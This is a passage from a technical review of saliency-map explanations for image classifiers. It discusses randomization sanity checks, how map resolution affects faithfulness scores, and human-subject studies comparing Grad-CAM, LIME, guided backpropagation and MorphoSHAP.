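The last row outlines the object perfectly, although the gradient contains no information about it. The signs would reveal the problem, but a map of absolute values omits them.

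Smoothing doesn't seem to change whether a method passes. When Muzellec and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet50 with their frequency filter, the same methods passed and failed as without it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can distort the test's results. If every image has one obvious object on a plain background, maps of very different networks may all highlight that object because there is little else to highlight.

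Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections to the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still produce the same activations, and strongly active channels will probably still contribute a lot to the output, so some similarity between the maps is reasonable. They also show that uninformative, noisy maps do very well on the test because two noisy maps are never alike, which gives scattered maps an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

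Randomising from the input upwards avoids the first objection because it changes the early activations straight away, but it does not remove the advantage of noise. Ntrougkas and colleagues used this order in their test of P-TAME.

Unrelated maps are more likely to correlate strongly by chance when they are coarse. The correlation between two unrelated maps has a standard deviation of about 0.14 if each has 49 independent values, but only 0.004 if each has 50,176. A correlation of 0.3 for a single image could therefore be chance for a Grad-CAM map from a ResNet, but this is very unlikely for a pixel map with independent values. Researchers need to average over many images before they compare the two kinds of map.

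Conversely, a map can change even though the classifier's behaviour doesn't. Rao and colleagues point out that LRP can give very different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function in different ways. If the network is rewritten in a suitable way, even pixels that have no influence on the score can get high values. Part of an LRP map's look can therefore come from how the network was implemented.

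### How resolution affects faithfulness scores

The number and arrangement of a map's values can affect its score even in tests that remove pixels in order of importance, which seem to avoid judging a map by its look. Ntrougkas and colleagues argue that coarse maps have an advantage because 49 values are easier to order correctly than 3,136.

They use a pair of ranking tests. One removes the most relevant pixels first, so a low score is better. The other removes the least relevant first, so a high score is better. Both remove seven different shares of the image, from 10% to 90%, fill the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and average the share of predictions that stay the same. These are the results for P-TAME's maps of a ResNet50 with different auxiliary networks, in per cent:

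| Auxiliary network | Values in the map | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3,136 | 26.13 | 71.27 |
| ResNet18, ten classes | 3,136 | 28.32 | 64.53 |
| MobileNetV3 | 49 | 24.28 | 69.13 |
| MnasNet | 49 | 26.77 | 66.76 |

Ntrougkas and colleagues say that MobileNetV3's coarse maps gave modest improvements on both tests. In their figures, MobileNetV3 beats ResNet18 only when the most relevant pixels are removed first. It did worse on the other test, and MnasNet's equally coarse maps did worse on both. The two ResNet18 rows have the same resolution but differ by almost 7 points on the second test, so feature quality matters too.

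The results for other methods support the argument somewhat more. When Ntrougkas and colleagues explained the same ResNet50 with RISE, which uses a 7×7 grid, RISE beat P-TAME on both tests, scoring 23.42 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 73.74 when the least relevant were. On ViT-B/16, however, RISE did worse than P-TAME on the first test (36.85 against 33.89) and better on the second (76.28 against 73.01).

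Filling the gaps may also favour some arrangements of pixels over others. Suppose a bright stripe has the values 10, 30, 30, 30, 10. If the test removes only the middle pixel, filling the gap from its neighbours restores it to 30. If the test removes all three bright pixels, the gap is filled with 10 and the stripe disappears. Removing the top pixels of a map of specks first therefore does little damage to the prediction, which counts against the map. Removing its lowest pixels first leaves the prediction intact for the same reason, which counts in its favour. This could explain why a coarse map can gain on one test and lose on the other, but P-TAME's finer maps aren't specks, so the effect there may be small.

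A method can also score well because it optimises something close to what the test measures. Muzellec and colleagues suggest this may be why perturbation methods tend to outperform gradient methods, and give occlusion and the deletion test as an example. The example is unconvincing because occlusion scored 0.20 on their combined insertion and deletion measure, barely above the plain gradient's 0.18.

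Opti-CAM fits its channel weights to maximise the class score of the masked image. In Ntrougkas and colleagues' comparison on ResNet50, masking with Opti-CAM's full maps raised the classifier's confidence on 90.87% of images, while no other method exceeded 54%. With only the top 15% of pixels kept, Opti-CAM raised confidence on 1.79% of images, the lowest share of any method. It also came last on both ranking tests.

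A fairer study of resolution would change only the size of a map's cells. Averaging a 56×56 P-TAME map in blocks of 8×8 gives a 7×7 map from the same classifier, features and training. If the coarse version scores higher, the test favours coarse maps, at least for that method. If it scores lower, the classifier's output confirms that the finer values contained information.

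## How people read smooth, scattered and blocky maps

Faithfulness tests such as insertion and deletion involve only a map and a classifier, so they can't show whether the map helps a person. Studies with people may measure which map they like, how much they trust the map or the classifier, or how well they can predict what the classifier will do. The results can differ. For example, someone may like a map that neatly outlines a dog and trust the classifier more because of it, but still not foresee that the classifier fails on dogs seen from behind.

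### Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME

A 2025 online experiment measured all three outcomes for a smooth map (Grad-CAM), a fine-grained one (guided backpropagation) and a blocky one (LIME). The 168 people in the final sample had degrees in information or communication technology, and about half had no experience with saliency maps. Each person saw only one type of map.

The experiment had 12 rounds, each about a different ImageNet class. In each round, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how accurately a ResNet50 classified that class. They then predicted which of six other photographs the model would classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust on scales from 1 to 5.

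| Average result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the maps | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than LIME or guided backpropagation. It also led to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME, but the difference from guided backpropagation was not significant. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. The researchers had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best on both ratings and predictions, because they thought human perception favours edges over surfaces.

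Grad-CAM's advantage was small, about two fewer mistakes than with LIME over the 72 photographs that each person judged. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the maps helped. A ResNet50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the photographs in the experiment were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about 24% of the time.

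The instructions may have contributed to the mistakes. They told participants that a classifier is probably working well if the map highlights an object's distinctive features, and probably not if it highlights the background. Participants had to pass a comprehension test that included this rule. But a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them can be right about nearly every boat, and people following the rule would underestimate it.

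### Mathematical measures gave a different winner

The researchers also computed seven mathematical measures for the maps that participants saw:

| Measure | Better score | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Entropy | Lower | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
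| Sparseness | Disputable | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 |
| Sensitivity to small image changes | Lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Share of saliency inside object boxes | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Monotonicity is the correlation between the pixels' saliency and the class probability as the pixels are restored. The researchers counted guided backpropagation as best on four of the seven measures and Grad-CAM as best on two, although Grad-CAM had helped people most.

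They treated a low sparseness score as better, which made Grad-CAM the most concise method. This is probably a mistake, because Quantus, the software library they used, computes sparseness as a Gini index, which is higher for sparser maps. Treating a high score as sparser also agrees with the entropy results, in which guided backpropagation has the most concentrated maps. Guided backpropagation would then be best on five measures, and the contrast with people's performance would be even stronger.

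The researchers also checked whether people did better on classes whose maps had better scores. Estimates were more accurate for classes with sparser guided backpropagation maps and for classes with higher-entropy (more spread-out) Grad-CAM maps, so no single level of concentration seems to suit both kinds of map. These links are weak evidence because there were only 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. One class with unusual maps and an easily guessed accuracy could therefore have a large effect.

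People's estimates were also better when more of the saliency fell inside the object boxes, for both Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. The rule in the instructions could explain this, because under it a map that stays on the object suggests high accuracy, which is a good guess for most ImageNet classes. *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) had found that localisation scores were a poor guide to how well maps help people judge a classifier's predictions.

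### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, included the comparison that the 2025 experiment lacked. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed results from about 240 for each of three tasks, split into eight groups of roughly 30. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of what stands out visually in a photograph, made without using the classifier. The other six each saw maps from one attribution method.

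Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, the maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs, and repeated the procedure twice with other photographs. The new photographs never came with maps, so a map could not give away the answer and could help only by teaching people something general about the classifier.

The three tasks needed different kinds of information:

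- **Husky or wolf:** the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves:** the classifier distinguished two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by leaf shape, so small features such as veins and edges mattered.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** the classifier was wrong about half of the photographs, and participants had to anticipate its mistakes.

The scores below are people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, over all three rounds. A score above 1 means the maps helped, and bold marks a significant improvement.

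| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times image | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps reached 84% accuracy in the last round, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. A soft highlight over the snow is enough to show that the classifier uses the background, and fine detail adds little. Specks along the edges of leaves may be more useful when the evidence is a vein or a tooth on the margin. The leaf results show that a scattered map can be useful, but not that it works better there, since the plain gradient's 1.13 and Grad-CAM's 1.10 are nearly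 the same.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed where the classifier's evidence was but not what it was. If the ears are bright in photographs of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or colour, and smoothing or sharpening the map wouldn't help. Consistent with this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

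They also tested whether simpler maps are more useful, measuring complexity by JPEG file size. In the husky task, the method with the simplest maps helped most. The leaf results were inconclusive, and complexity didn't explain the failure with the foxes. Deletion test scores were no better at predicting usefulness, and if anything the more faithful methods were slightly less useful.

### The map people choose

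The 2025 experiment found almost no difference in satisfaction, perhaps because nobody could compare one type of map with another. Preferences can be much stronger when maps appear side by side. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) tested this with 43 people and photographs from 150 ImageNet classes. The paper's own method, also called MorphoSHAP, computes Shapley values for connected regions that are brighter or darker than a threshold. The regions can be nested, and each pixel's value is the sum of the values of all the regions that contain it. The resulting map is a patchwork with hard edges.

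In the first part of the study, participants saw a heatmap and a version of the photograph that showed only its most important area. They chose the object's name from four options or answered "Not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method, so a broad map had no advantage from revealing more of the photograph. Participants then saw the whole photograph, its correct label and the maps from all four methods, and chose the one or two they found clearest and most accurate.

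| Method | Object named correctly | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| SHAP's Partition Explainer | 81.6% | Not reported |

People named objects most accurately with Grad-CAM but chose its maps least often of the three methods with reported preferences. This gap is probably due in part to the instructions to avoid maps that were too broad to be informative, which count against soft blobs. The test by Prabhakaran and colleagues shows only that accuracy differed among the four methods, not that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class, as they conclude.

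Because people were asked to name the object, this part of the study measures how recognisable the highlighted area is, rather than how well people can predict the classifier's answer. If a visible patch contains a dog's face, a person will say "dog" even if the classifier called the photograph a cat. Another study, *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), comes closer to testing whether people understand the classifier. It used photographs with at least two different objects and asked 200 people which class the model was focusing on. It then revealed the answer and asked how well the heatmap conveyed it. The first question has a correct answer, but the second is a judgement people make after learning what the map was supposed to show.

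### Patterns and trust

Trust can also depend on the pattern. *IKIWISI* (2025) examined how people use a grid of red and green cells to judge vision-language models, which process both images and text. When the colours alternated like a checkerboard, participants almost always trusted the model less. A row of a single colour gave them a good impression before they inspected it closely. Most participants looked at only some of the cells.

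This is only indirect evidence about saliency maps. Frequent colour changes from one frame to the next may mean that the model's answers are inconsistent, which would be a reason to trust it less. Alternating values in a gradient map may come from max-pooling and be unrelated to whether the classification is correct. If people react to them as they do to colour changes, they could distrust a good classifier because its map is scattered. In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, the students put more trust in the cleaner maps of less accurate networks, which suggests that people could also trust a worse classifier because its map is clean.

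### Readable regions and misleading locations

Designers of region-based methods often argue that large regions are easier to read than single pixels. Hartley and colleagues cite the popularity of Grad-CAM and LIME as a sign of this, though they also warn that Grad-CAM's coarse cells can mislead. They object that pixel methods score every pixel separately, with no coherence over larger areas.

Grad-CAM's popularity is weak evidence that people understand its maps, since it is also fast and easy to use. Hartley and colleagues used automatic measures instead of testing readability with people, because human ratings are prone to confirmation bias and people may judge how they would interpret the photograph rather than how the network does.

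Other studies have tested part of the argument. Grad-CAM helped people more than the pixel-level methods in the husky task, and more than guided backpropagation in the 2025 accuracy estimates. But LIME also uses large regions, and its users did no better than those who saw guided backpropagation, so large regions alone don't seem to make a map useful. In the leaf task, people learned from pixel maps even though those maps lack coherence.

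None of these experiments tested whether coarse maps mislead people about location. Suppose a classifier relies on a dog's eye and the Grad-CAM map shows a blob over the whole head. A person could correctly predict that the classifier will recognise other dogs' heads, yet wrongly believe that it uses the ears. To reveal the mistake, researchers would have to ask about location, for example by having people mark the smallest area that the classifier needs. They could then blur the rest of the photograph and check whether the class score drops.

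### The look or the method?

These studies change the method along with the map's appearance, so they can't show that smoothness, scatter or blockiness caused a result. A Grad-CAM map and a LIME map can highlight different parts of the same photograph. If people do better with Grad-CAM, that may be because of where the highlights are, rather than their soft edges.

The display also differed between methods in the 2025 experiment. Grad-CAM's map showed the photograph clearly beneath its colours, LIME's showed it faintly, and guided backpropagation's didn't show it at all. The original photograph appeared directly above every map, but with guided backpropagation people had to match the two by eye. The researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain Grad-CAM's advantage.

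Some studies hold part of the procedure constant. Bhusal and colleagues used the plain gradient throughout but compared differently trained classifiers, so the maps' contents changed as well. Prabhakaran and colleagues equalised the visible area in the naming task, but the method still determined which part of the image was visible. No published study seems to have changed only how a single saliency map was drawn.

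A fairly simple study could show one group a 7×7 Grad-CAM map enlarged by bilinear interpolation, and another the same 49 values as flat squares, with the same colours over the same photograph. A third group would see no map. If the first two groups predicted the classifier's output equally well but trusted the classifier to different degrees, the difference in trust would come from the interpolation alone.
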